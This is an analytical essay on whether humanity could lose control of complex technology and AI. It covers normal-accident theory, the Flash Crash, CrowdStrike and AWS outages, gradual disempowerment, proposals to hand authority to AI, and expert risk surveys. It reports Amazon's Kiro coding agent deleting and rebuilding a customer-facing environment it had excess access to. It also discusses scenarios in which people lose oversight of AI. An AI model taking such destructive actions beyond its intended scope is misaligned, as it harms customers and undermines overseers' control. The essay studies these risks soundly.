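Perrow wrote about single plants, ships and aircraft. Failures would threaten humanity's control of its future only if they spread through many of the systems that a civilisation needs. Manheim argues in *The Fragile World Hypothesis* that failures might eventually spread this widely.

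Nick Bostrom compared inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls are white (good inventions) or grey (mixed ones), but there may be a black one that destroys the civilisation that draws it. Manheim builds on this comparison, suggesting that civilisation could collapse without drawing a black ball, because white and grey ones can make it fragile as they accumulate. The hypothesis is that if technological development continues indefinitely, fragility will increase until the chance of a shock big enough to cause complete collapse approaches certainty.

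The simplest version of the argument concerns a system that needs every one of its parts. If part i fails with probability Fᵢ, and the failures are independent, the chance that the whole system fails is:

1 − (1 − F₁)(1 − F₂)…(1 − Fₙ)

An old family farm needed the family, a blacksmith and some draft animals. If each had a 2% chance of failing in a given year, the chance of at least one failing was about 6%. A modern farm may also need satellite positioning, specialised chips, an internet connection and remote servers. With 20 such inputs, each with the same 2% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failing is about 33%.

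Backups greatly reduce this risk. If each of the 20 inputs had an independent backup with the same 2% failure rate, the chance of losing both an input and its backup would be 0.04%, and the chance of this happening to at least one of the 20 would be about 0.8%. Manheim accepts that well-designed computer networks are resilient for similar reasons. But designers provide backups only for the faults they expect, and only as many as they think they need.

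Backups may also share a dependency that no one knows about. Carmakers had tried to reduce supply chain risks, but after the 2011 tsunami in Japan shut down a pigment factory, they found that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought from it. Manheim cites research on several industries in which 12% to 13% of firms' direct suppliers relied on the same suppliers further up the chain. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) also illustrates Perrow's theory with a hypothetical example in which a minor disruption to a highly optimised supply chain could cause a system-wide collapse. The car industry, however, survived its paint shortage.

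Companies have a reason to spend too little on preventing such failures. Suppose a company has a 1% chance of a failure that would bankrupt it, costing it $10 million and everyone else another $90 million. Preventing the failure is worth up to $100,000 to the company but $1 million to society. Resilience is therefore what economists call a public good, which people tend to provide too little of because they pay the whole cost and get only part of the benefit.

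Moderate spending may even make things worse. If it makes failures rare but still possible, people keep adding to the system for longer, so there is more to collapse when it fails.

The hypothesis rests on three assumptions, and Manheim says it fails if any of them is false. At least one critical system, such as farming or transport, must keep trading resilience for efficiency. Growth must not make resources so abundant that everyone can easily afford resilience. Some weaknesses must also stay hard to find. For individual failures to become a collapse, people must also be unable to return to simpler systems, complexity must build up between failures, and the failures must either trigger each other or share a cause.

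Each of these is plausible. Proof-checking software, for example, could make hidden faults much easier to find. But requiring all of them to hold forever is a demanding condition. Manheim says that the risk is likely not yet critical. But refuting the hypothesis would show only that collapse isn't inevitable, while zero risk requires collapse to be impossible.

### The Flash Crash

Fast computer trading caused one of the clearest failures of this kind. On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones share index fell almost 1,000 points, or about 9%, below its opening level, losing about 600 of those points in five minutes. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes two US regulators' account of the crash.

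At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund group started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures that track the S&P 500 share index. The program aimed to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. Other traders bought the first contracts. Then high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within seconds, started passing contracts back and forth. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 they traded more than 27,000 contracts but kept only about 200. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster.

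By 2:45:28, buy orders in the market had fallen to less than 1% of their level at the start of the day. At that moment an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to recover. But some individual shares kept falling, and a few sold for a penny. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from their earlier levels. Most prices were back to normal by 3:08, and the exchanges later cancelled the extreme trades.

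This is close to what Perrow described, because the programs that caused the trouble were mostly working as designed. How much each program contributed is still disputed. Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders followed the same pattern during the crash as on the three days before it. These traders and the slower market makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts, so they couldn't have absorbed 75,000. Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, had also placed large orders and then cancelled them, and in 2015 the US futures regulator held him at least significantly responsible for the imbalance.

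During the crash of 6 May 2010, an automatic pause that people had installed beforehand worked before anyone understood the problem. No committee could have decided on a pause within the same second. CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, a list of the official inquiries, dates the regulators' main findings to 30 September, almost five months after the crash, which lasted about 36 minutes. New rules introduced afterward didn't prevent another crash on 24 August 2015, when the prices of many exchange-traded funds diverged from the value of the shares they held.

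### The CrowdStrike update

The failure of July 2024 began with Falcon, a CrowdStrike security program that runs in the innermost part of the Windows operating system and regularly receives new data about possible attacks. CrowdStrike released a faulty update at 04:09 UTC on 19 July and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27 (CrowdStrike, *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)*, 2024). By then the update had sent more than 8 million Windows computers into a loop of crashing and restarting (TechTarget, *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*). Television stations went off the air, air travel was in disarray and hospitals cancelled appointments (The Independent, *CrowdStrike reveals ‘root cause’ of global Microsoft meltdown*).

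CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes several small mistakes that were harmless separately. One part of Falcon expected 21 values, but another supplied only 20. Nobody noticed because the tests and earlier updates used a wildcard, which matches anything, for the 21st, so Falcon never had to read it. The 19 July update was the first that required Falcon to do so. The software that checked updates was written as if all 21 values would be present, so it approved the update. When Falcon tried to read the missing value, it read beyond the end of its list and crashed Windows.

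The new feature had passed a stress test in March, and four updates that used it had worked, so the company trusted its checks and sent the fifth to every customer without trying it on a small group first. The failure was widespread because so many machines ran the same software. Mac and Linux computers, which didn't receive the update, kept working.

Withdrawing the update didn't repair the computers that had already crashed. Many couldn't stay on long enough to download a fix, so technicians had to repair them one at a time. By 29 July, about 99% of the Windows machines running Falcon were back online. CrowdStrike says this particular failure can't happen again, which is probably true. The missing check on the length of a list was an ordinary programming mistake that somebody could have caught. Perrow would argue that there are other combinations nobody has thought to test.

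### The Amazon outage

The third case involves AI, though not an advanced AI trying to escape. In mid-December 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other companies, had a 13-hour outage in a tool that shows customers their spending. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the Financial Times' account, which relied on four people familiar with the matter. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes, and Kiro chose to delete and rebuild the environment it was working on. Amazon normally required a second person to approve such changes, but these engineers didn't need approval.

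Amazon rejected this account and blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls". It said that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual change, that the outage affected only one service in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers had asked about it. Palyekar, Sultan and Ghosh, reporting for Reuters, add that the region was in mainland China. The Financial Times described a second outage involving another Amazon AI tool, but Amazon denied that any second event had affected AWS.

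The two explanations of the December outage are compatible. Kiro could delete the system only because somebody had given it too much access, and the access did no harm until Kiro used it that way. Amazon's remedy, requiring a second reviewer, makes sense under either explanation. It's less clear that the outage was a normal accident in Perrow's sense. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that applying Perrow's theory to an AI system requires explaining the interactions involved, and the public accounts describe only one agent with too much access.

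A similar argument followed some outages of Amazon's shopping site in March 2026. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Amazon said only one of the incidents involved AI and none involved AI-written code. But Nolan reports that an internal document had listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor until somebody deleted the reference before a meeting. Outsiders can't easily learn from a company's failures when that company is the main source of information about them.

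A much larger AWS failure, in October 2025, involved no AI agent. University of Colorado Boulder's *AWS down* (2025) reports that it disrupted Zoom, Venmo, Snapchat and Reddit for hours. Amazon traced it to a timing flaw in automated software that left an important internal address record empty. The software couldn't repair the record, so engineers had to. The October outage is better evidence for both Perrow and Manheim, because it combined an unforeseen interaction with thousands of businesses' dependence on one provider.

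### Organisations that rarely fail

Other researchers think that Perrow was too pessimistic. AHRQ (2019), a summary by the US government's agency for healthcare research, says that under his theory a major accident becomes more likely over time in some settings, whatever people do to increase safety. In the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and others at Berkeley looked for organisations that had avoided such accidents. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and an electricity company, which all had remarkably few serious accidents even though their work was dangerous and complicated.

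These became known as high-reliability organisations. They train constantly, report small mistakes and keep spare people and equipment. They also address Perrow's dilemma about drills and improvisation by changing who makes decisions to suit the situation. An aircraft carrier, for example, has a strict hierarchy for routine work, but during flight operations authority moves to whoever knows most about the problem, and even a junior sailor can stop a landing.

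The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of US nuclear weapons. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At a base in Wisconsin, faulty wiring made the alarm sound as the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer drove onto the runway and stopped them. Sagan found enough incidents like this to side mostly with Perrow, although an optimist could point out that none of them led to a nuclear explosion.

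The Berkeley research shows that people can run some hazardous systems very safely for a long time, but it is harder to apply to civilisation as a whole. An aircraft carrier has one commander, a generous budget and plenty of chances to practise, whereas nobody commands the world's supply chains. A company that pays for more resilience than its competitors may also lose business to them.

Complexity can also add to people's capacity to respond. Somarouthu (2026), in *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents*, describes an alarm at 2:33 on a Sunday morning on the service behind Kiro. In less than 14 minutes, an AI agent narrowed the cause to two possibilities and recommended what to do next. The engineer on duty read the findings and made the decision by typing one sentence. Nearly 97% of the agent's actions only read information, and people can require approval for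 the rest. This is a success story from the team that makes the product, but it is a real example of automation supplying the variety that Ashby's law requires. Bainbridge might ask how well the engineer would cope if the agent were wrong.

### Recovering when everything fails

People regained control in all three cases, within minutes, hours or days. This is evidence against the view that complex technology inevitably escapes its makers' control. The failures also show that temporary, local loss of control happens regularly, even at companies with excellent engineers.

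These recoveries are weaker evidence about a global failure, because each depended on something the failure hadn't reached. The exchange's safeguard was still working when buyers disappeared. CrowdStrike's customers still had electricity and technicians who could get to work. If enough systems failed together, the people and tools needed to repair one might depend on another that was also down. Something like this happened on a small scale in Italy in September 2003, when power cuts disabled parts of the communication network that controlled the power stations, which made the blackout worse. Power was back across Italy within about a day, partly because neighboring countries still had electricity.

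Societies have also recovered from much worse than a computer failure. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's population, and the Second World War destroyed whole cities, which people rebuilt within a couple of decades. These are better evidence of resilience than the three modern cases because the damage was much greater. But most people in the 14th century grew food near where they lived, with tools that a local smith could mend. These recoveries are weaker evidence about a society that can't feed itself without satellites, chip factories and remote servers.

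No permanent, global failure of complex technology is on record, but one could still happen. The smaller failures that have occurred don't show that it will. An outage that grounds aircraft for a day may come nowhere near starting a chain of events that ends civilisation, and nobody has traced such a chain from beginning to end. Even a very bad failure would probably lead to some hard years and then recovery. If so, the risk of losing control of complex technology without advanced AI is low.

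To establish that the risk is zero, someone would have to show that people will always keep enough simple, independent fallbacks to start again from. People still have some. When the CrowdStrike update disabled their computers, many hospitals and doctors' surgeries went back to pen and paper, which works as long as staff know how to work that way.

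## Whether people could hand over control little by little

People could lose control of their future while everything works well and hardly anyone complains, whereas they would notice a failed power grid or stock market and want to repair it. Gradual disempowerment is the step-by-step loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, the state and culture. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this loss could become permanent even if AI never made a sudden leap in ability and no AI system tried to seize power.

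### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why markets and governments do roughly what people want. People steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or refusing to buy things, and neither can run without people. Kulveit and colleagues think the second reason is probably more important, and easy to overlook because it has been true of every society so far.

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national income has gone to workers for over a century. Companies depend on customers, most of whom have money to spend because companies need their work.

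Governments also need people to pay taxes and to serve as police and soldiers who will follow orders. A ruler who ruins the population loses revenue, and troops may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives. Countries that depend on oil revenue give some idea of what happens when a government needs its citizens less. Such a government can use oil money to buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and give less attention to everyone else.

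Culture depends on people to spread its beliefs and customs, so an ideology that destroys its followers tends to disappear with them. This safeguard is weak, since many harmful ideologies have lasted for generations, but it has limited the damage they could do.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that needing people has kept institutions from drifting too far from what people want. This does not require companies or rulers to be kind, and the researchers do not claim that existing institutions are just.

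### How AI could remove the need for people

Earlier machines took over tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to other tasks. AI could eventually do those other tasks too. If it did, most people would no longer earn their income from wages, and governments would tax AI companies' profits instead of workers' wages. Automated surveillance and weapons would also replace many of the police and soldiers who might have refused an order.

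Culture could also come to depend less on people. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes behaved like a moody, hostile character called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. According to Kulveit and colleagues, models from other companies now adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it is an early example of a cultural pattern that spreads partly because AI models can easily reproduce it.

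Competition is the main reason to expect people to hand over control gradually. A company whose managers approve every decision may lose business to one that lets AI decide faster. Training an expert takes years, while anyone with enough computers can copy an AI system. Employers also pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for human staff, but have few similar obligations for AI. Once people expect AI to take over a job, fewer of them train for it, which makes AI more necessary.

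Suppose companies run by AI start with 1% of a market, and the ratio of their sales to everyone else's grows by 20% a year. They will have about half the market after 25 years and 99% after 50. No manager has to change their mind about AI, because the cautious companies fall behind. The calculation assumes that the AI-run companies keep their advantage, which they might not if customers preferred companies run by people or if a law removed it.

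Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever because they own shares or receive payments from the state, but they direct a shrinking part of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Even relative disempowerment would mean humanity had lost control if people could no longer reverse it.

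### Why one safeguard might not protect another

One reply is that the economy, the state and culture keep one another in check. If AI takes people's jobs, for example, the government can tax AI companies and pay everyone an income.

That would prevent poverty, but people would then depend on the government for their income while the government no longer depended on them for taxes. Their political power would have to survive without economic power to support it. Similarly, a government that protects people from manipulative AI content gains more say over what they read, including about the government itself. Companies that profit from AI can also spend some of the money on lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

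The tobacco example supports both sides, because governments did eventually restrict smoking. Kulveit and colleagues say that the links between these systems are "agnostic to human values", so people can regain influence through them as well as lose it. This part of the argument shows that the safeguards might fail together, but it gives little idea of how likely that is.

### Why obedient AI would not be enough

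Most alignment research aims to make each AI system do what its developer or user intends. Kulveit and colleagues argue that society could drift away from what people want even if every system did this perfectly.

Suppose 100 companies are each deciding whether to let AI replace their managers. Each company that does so earns its owner an extra $1 million but slightly weakens people's influence over the economy, which costs each of the 100 owners the equivalent of $50,000. An obedient AI adviser would correctly tell each company that its owner stands to gain $950,000. But if all 100 companies follow this advice, each owner gains $1 million but loses the equivalent of $5 million.

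The prices are artificial, since nobody knows what a little influence over the economy is worth. But the problem arises because each AI adviser serves its own client and nobody has asked it to look after the other 99, not because any adviser has made a mistake or has a hidden goal.

Obedient AI might also help people out of this trap. All 100 owners would be better off if they agreed to keep their managers, and AI could help them negotiate. Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest better bargaining tools and AI delegates that represent people's interests. But each company would still gain $950,000 by breaking the agreement, so aligning each system with its user wouldn't be enough. Somebody would also have to enforce the agreement.

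### Dependence that costs too much to undo

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) explains why people who hand control to AI little by little might become unable to take it back if they dislike the results. AI systems begin by writing emails and handling paperwork. Later they manage whole departments, and then supply chains too complicated for any person to follow. As business speeds up, companies need still more AI to keep pace. Eventually nobody can remove it without wrecking the markets and infrastructure that people depend on. Governments can't easily remove it from their armies either, because a force without AI would lose to one that had it.

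Each decision in this story saves time or money and looks sensible when somebody makes it. The off switch may still work at the end, but using it would deprive people of their livelihoods.

People can depend on a technology without losing control of it. They have depended on electricity for a century and still decide what to use it for. But AI can also make decisions, such as who gets a loan or which target to bomb. If people rely on AI for such decisions and can no longer tell good ones from bad ones, they may keep the right to overrule it without knowing when they should.

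Within a generation, people could lose the knowledge needed to do a job themselves. Suppose people in a certain profession work for 30 years, their ages are evenly spread, and employers stop hiring because AI does the job. After 15 years, half of the human experts have retired and the rest are badly out of practice, since they don't get even the occasional difficult faults that Bainbridge's operators dealt with. After 30 years, all have retired, and anyone who wanted to revive the profession would have to learn it from books, recordings or the AI.

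Some skills may fade much faster. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced AI that helps to find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The study compared examinations the doctors did without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before, and in 22.4% of 648 patients after. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the fall probably isn't just chance.

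AI may not have caused the fall, because this was an observational study and other things also changed. The centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, so the doctors may have been more rushed. The study was also too short to show whether the loss would last or whether practice would restore the skill. If AI is always available and finds more adenomas than doctors do, patients may be better off anyway. But the doctors would be less able to manage without it, or to notice if it began to miss things.

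### How much people have handed over so far

People have probably handed programming to AI faster than any other work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that developers later reversed didn't rise.

These results help explain why companies delegate, since few would turn down twice the output with no visible drop in quality. But they are less reassuring about oversight. If the number of changes doubles and the same share is reversed, the number of reversed changes doubles. People also have twice as many changes to check, and they can reverse only the mistakes they notice.

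Writing code is also different from deciding what the code should do. Anthropic said that Claude wrote over 90% of its codebase in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). AI also wrote most of the production code at Google DeepMind, but about 88% of code changes there still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). So programmers seem to have handed over most of the writing and much less of the judgement. The 88% figure would be more informative if Google published it regularly, because readers could see whether it was holding steady, which would be reassuring, or falling rapidly. It may also include changes that a person only glanced at before approving.

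Outside programming, there is less sign of a handover. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) describes a lecture by Ball, who leads a team at OpenAI that studies AI's long-term effects on society. He argued that if people who expect AI to displace humans had heard five or ten years ago what it can do today, they would have predicted far more joblessness and disempowerment than there is. This is a good reason to doubt that capable AI quickly pushes people aside. But today's systems still need a lot of help, and Ball conceded that he could be wrong if autonomous AI companies begin to beat human ones.

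Kulveit and colleagues propose more direct measurements, such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes and the amount of money it spends without supervision. Those figures would be better measures of control than the amount of code AI writes.

### Whether people would fight back

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds a smooth decline implausible. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues treat technology as the driving force and people as onlookers. He also objects that the feedback loops they describe only make things worse, whereas in real societies people who are losing out tend to resist.

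English textile workers, the Luddites, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. In 2023, Hollywood writers went on strike, partly to demand rules on the use of AI. Jedlička expects more such resistance because many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled and may be better at organising than the Luddites were. People also often try to get back a freedom they value when they feel that someone is taking it away. Even friendly AI systems might provoke this reaction if they seemed to be running people's lives.

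Predictions can also change what happens. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. A prediction that AI will disempower everyone could instead frighten people into preventing it. Jedlička calls a strong reaction of this kind a "social singularity", in which the expectation of extremely powerful AI changes society enough to redirect the technology, perhaps before such AI exists.

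He also doubts that the same thing would happen everywhere. The European Union has stricter AI laws and stronger protection for workers than the United States, and the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls companies and public debate. Political decisions can set a technology's course for a long time, as Britain's Gauge Act of 1846 did by setting a standard width for railway track. For disempowerment to be "global and permanent", as Kulveit and colleagues put it, very different political systems would have to reach the same outcome.

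This is a serious objection to treating gradual disempowerment as the default. Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest mainly to argue that a government with advanced AI could predict and suppress it. They say less about what people might do before any government had that power.

But resistance can fail. The Luddites didn't stop the mechanisation of weaving, and Jedlička accepts that their direct impact was short-lived. He expects some people to defend AI because their jobs or profits depend on it, and warns that a failed revolt could strengthen whoever is in power. Differences between countries may not protect people either. If the countries that delegate most become the richest and best armed, the others will have to keep up or fall under their influence. Jedlička writes that some paths may end in disempowerment and that control "could still be lost permanently". His argument supports a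 lower estimate of the probability of a gradual handover, but not an estimate of zero.

A simple model helps to show how resistance could work for a long time and then fail. Let H be people's influence over society, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). Competition reduces it by d each year. People push back, but they need both a reason to do so, which grows as they lose influence, and enough remaining influence to succeed. If c measures how effectively they push back, then:

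yearly change in H = c × H × (1 − H) − d

Suppose c is 0.2 and d is 0.032. Starting from full influence, H falls to 0.8, where resistance balances competition. If a war or a crisis lowers it to 0.5, it climbs back to 0.8. But if anything pushes it below 0.2, people are too weak to recover, and it falls to zero. If competition intensifies until d is above 0.05, resistance can't balance it at any level of H, and H falls to zero wherever it starts.

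The numbers are invented, and nobody knows how to measure H. But the model shows how Kulveit and colleagues could be right that the loss of control becomes irreversible beyond some point, even if Jedlička is right that people will push back hard.

### Whether people need to work to keep power

Another reply is that people would not lose power even if AI did nearly all the work. Pensioners don't work, yet politicians are afraid of upsetting them. Shareholders can replace a chief executive without working for the company, and courts protect people's property whether or not the owners are useful. Norway has had an enormous oil income for decades and is still a democracy. So perhaps people could live as owners and voters in a world that machines run for them.

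Norway shows that a rich state doesn't inevitably ignore its citizens. But it was a democracy before it found oil, and its people still work, pay taxes and serve in its army. No country has yet tested whether democracy survives when almost nobody does these things.

Owning property may not be enough to keep power either. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that England's landed aristocrats began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. If a family's wealth grows by 3% a year while the economy grows by 10%, its wealth relative to the economy falls by about half in ten years and by 96% in fifty. People who owned shares in the AI companies could keep pace, but many people own no shares, and humanity as a whole would still have lost control if only a few owners kept it.

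Votes and court rulings have effect only if somebody carries them out. Today officials and police officers do this, and they can usually understand what they are enforcing. Kulveit and colleagues imagine politicians who ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. People would still vote, but their votes might have little effect on decisions that even the politicians no longer understood.

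This doesn't have to happen. A country could reserve certain offices for humans, keep its laws simple and require AI systems to obey its courts. If the systems reliably obeyed, owners and voters might keep their power for a very long time. This future is possible, and perhaps even likely in some countries, but it depends on institutions continuing to work after one of the main reasons they work has gone.

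### Handing over control on purpose

People might also decide that AI should be in charge. On 25 November 2026, Axios reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority to superintelligent systems. Mills (2026) explains in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that supporters of this view often mention self-driving cars. Once statistics show that these cars are safer than human drivers, it makes sense for people to drive less. By the same reasoning, if AI can cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, people will die if we refuse to let it decide.

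Mills also cited Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who had said in February that people would want AI to take over decisions where lives or safety were at stake. In a 2024 essay, Amodei had suggested that AI systems might one day distribute economic resources, perhaps according to principles derived from human values. But he had said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had often advocated human control of AI and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

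Amodei answered the same day. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He distinguished letting AI govern society, which he opposes, from letting it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, adds that Amodei wanted people to supervise AI that helps build its own successors, and that Axios stood by its report. According to The Straits Times, Amodei didn't address his earlier remarks.

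Other AI leaders had already spoken out against handing over control. Sam Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Alexandr Wang, who now leads AI at Meta and co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, said people "should not be okay" with one. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (quoted in Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*).

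His distinction between governing and completing a task is useful, but it doesn't prevent a gradual handover. Assessing one application for a disability benefit is a task. If AI assesses every application, drafts the rules and advises the minister on the budget, it is doing much of the work of governing, although nobody voted to put it in charge. His rivals' companies also sell systems that automate more and more work, so their opposition to a handover doesn't prevent one either.

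The comparison with cars works better for some decisions than others. Nearly everyone agrees on what a car crash is and wants fewer of them. But people disagree about how to balance freedom against safety, or the old against the young, so no statistic like the crash rate could show that an AI had governed better. A passenger who dislikes a self-driving car can also get out, which may be harder for people governed by an AI.

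That last difference matters most for control. People who delegate a decision and can take it back are still in control, just as voters are when they elect a government for five years. A handover that nobody could reverse would be more like electing a government forever, because even if everyone alive agreed to it, their grandchildren would have no say.

Some people in the industry think a permanent handover is coming whether or not anyone wants it. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes an unnamed employee of a large AI lab who could see no alternative to this for humanity after superintelligence. He didn't prefer this outcome, but thought it much better than everyone dying. Ball says he despises the belief that AI will inevitably take over from people, which he calls the industry's "silent consensus". One anonymous conversation and one critic's description are poor evidence of how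 many people hold this view, let alone whether it is true. The view still matters, because people who expect to lose control are less likely to try to keep it.

### What would make the risk zero

A gradual handover would carry no risk only if something always restored human influence when people lost too much of it, however strong the competition became. Public anger and elections sometimes do this now, but nobody has shown that they always will.

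Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing AI's revenues and limiting what AI systems can own. They expect these limits to be mostly stopgaps, because the more money a limit costs companies, the more they gain by evading it. In the earlier example, a tax that cancelled the AI-run companies' 20% advantage would keep them at 1% of the market. If a neighbouring country didn't impose the tax, its AI-run companies would keep growing, and the first country would come under pressure to drop the tax. The tax would have to apply everywhere, or the countries that kept it would need some way to withstand those that didn't.

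The mechanism also can't depend on the influence it is supposed to restore. An election won't help if the winners can't change what the machines do, and a right to overrule AI is little use to people who no longer understand the decisions. Kulveit and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment, although they thought it was still possible to intervene. In August 2026, Ball's team at OpenAI set out to study how to restructure a free society so that people keep their rights and agency (Ball, 2026, *Introducing Intelligence Age*).

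One partial answer might be a law under which every transfer of public authority to AI expires after five years unless voters renew it. Power would then return to people by default. But voters could safely let a transfer expire only if enough people still knew how to do the work.

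## What expert estimates say, and whether a nonzero answer matters

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists expert estimates of the risk from AI ranging from below 0.01% (Yann LeCun) to 99.9% (Roman Yampolskiy). Experts aren't always estimating the same thing. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, notes that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years, but only if nobody regulates AI or coordinates a slowdown. If Williams thinks regulation is very likely, his overall estimate could be lower than Irving's.

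Surveys at least put the same question to many people.

### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts sent a survey to about 20,000 people who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals. It offered them $50 each to respond, and 2,778 did. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the results. The survey asked respondents to imagine machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to say how good or bad the long-run effects would be. Each respondent also got one of three questions, chosen at random, about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

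| What the question asked about | Answers | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run effects, such as extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances causing extinction or severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, because humans can't control AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances causing it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The median is the middle answer, so at least half of those who replied put the risk at 5% or more. Serious concern about the danger is therefore not limited to a few eccentrics in the field.

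The wording about disempowerment is closer to loss of control than extinction alone would be, but AI Impacts' *FAQ* says nobody knows how much of the 5% is for literal extinction and how much is for other terrible outcomes. A respondent might also not consider it "similarly" severe if people lived comfortably but could no longer change course. None of the four questions covers failures of complex technology that don't involve advanced AI.

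### How many answered zero

Grace (2022) reports in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* that 25% of respondents to an earlier round of the survey gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of 0%, while 48% gave it at least 10%. So the claim of zero risk has had considerable support among AI researchers.

The view that the risk is zero probably has less support than the 25% of respondents who answered 0% suggests. The question asked people to divide 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, and someone who thought the worst outcome had a 0.01% chance might well have entered 0. AI Impacts suspects that many answers of 0% and 1% stood for tiny fractions of a percent.

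Grace and colleagues report that 64% of respondents in 2023 gave a nonzero probability to both the extremely good and the extremely bad outcome, so at most 36% gave the bad outcome zero. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reanalyzed the 1,321 answers about extinction or disempowerment and found that the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%. At least one respondent in 20 must therefore have answered zero or very close to it.

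### Superforecasters and specialists

AI researchers know about AI, but they may not be good at forecasting. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that included superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. They and several groups of specialists estimated the chance that AI would make humanity extinct by 2100. Grace and colleagues give the medians:

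| Group | Median | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10% to 0.75% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% | 1.00% to 4.03% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49% to 10.00% |
| General existential risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9% to 14.0% |

The superforecasters' median is about an eighth of the AI experts'. Anyone who trusts forecasting skill over technical knowledge has a reason to prefer the lower figure, though it is not zero. But superforecasters earned their reputation on questions settled within a few years, and nobody knows whether their skill extends to forecasts about 2100.

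Estimates from 2022 and 2023 may also be too old to rely on. The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts and superforecasters. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the panel raised its expectations of AI's impact between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026. A larger impact does not necessarily mean a larger risk, but the panel's views changed considerably in nine months.

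### How much the wording matters

In the 2023 survey, the median estimate was 5% that AI advances will cause human extinction, but 10% that humanity will die out because it can't control AI. The second event is one form of the first, so it can't be more likely. The same thing happened in 2022, and Grace suggested that it might just be because different people answered the two questions and the median fell near the boundary between 5% and 10%. Even so, a slight change of wording or respondents was enough to double the median.

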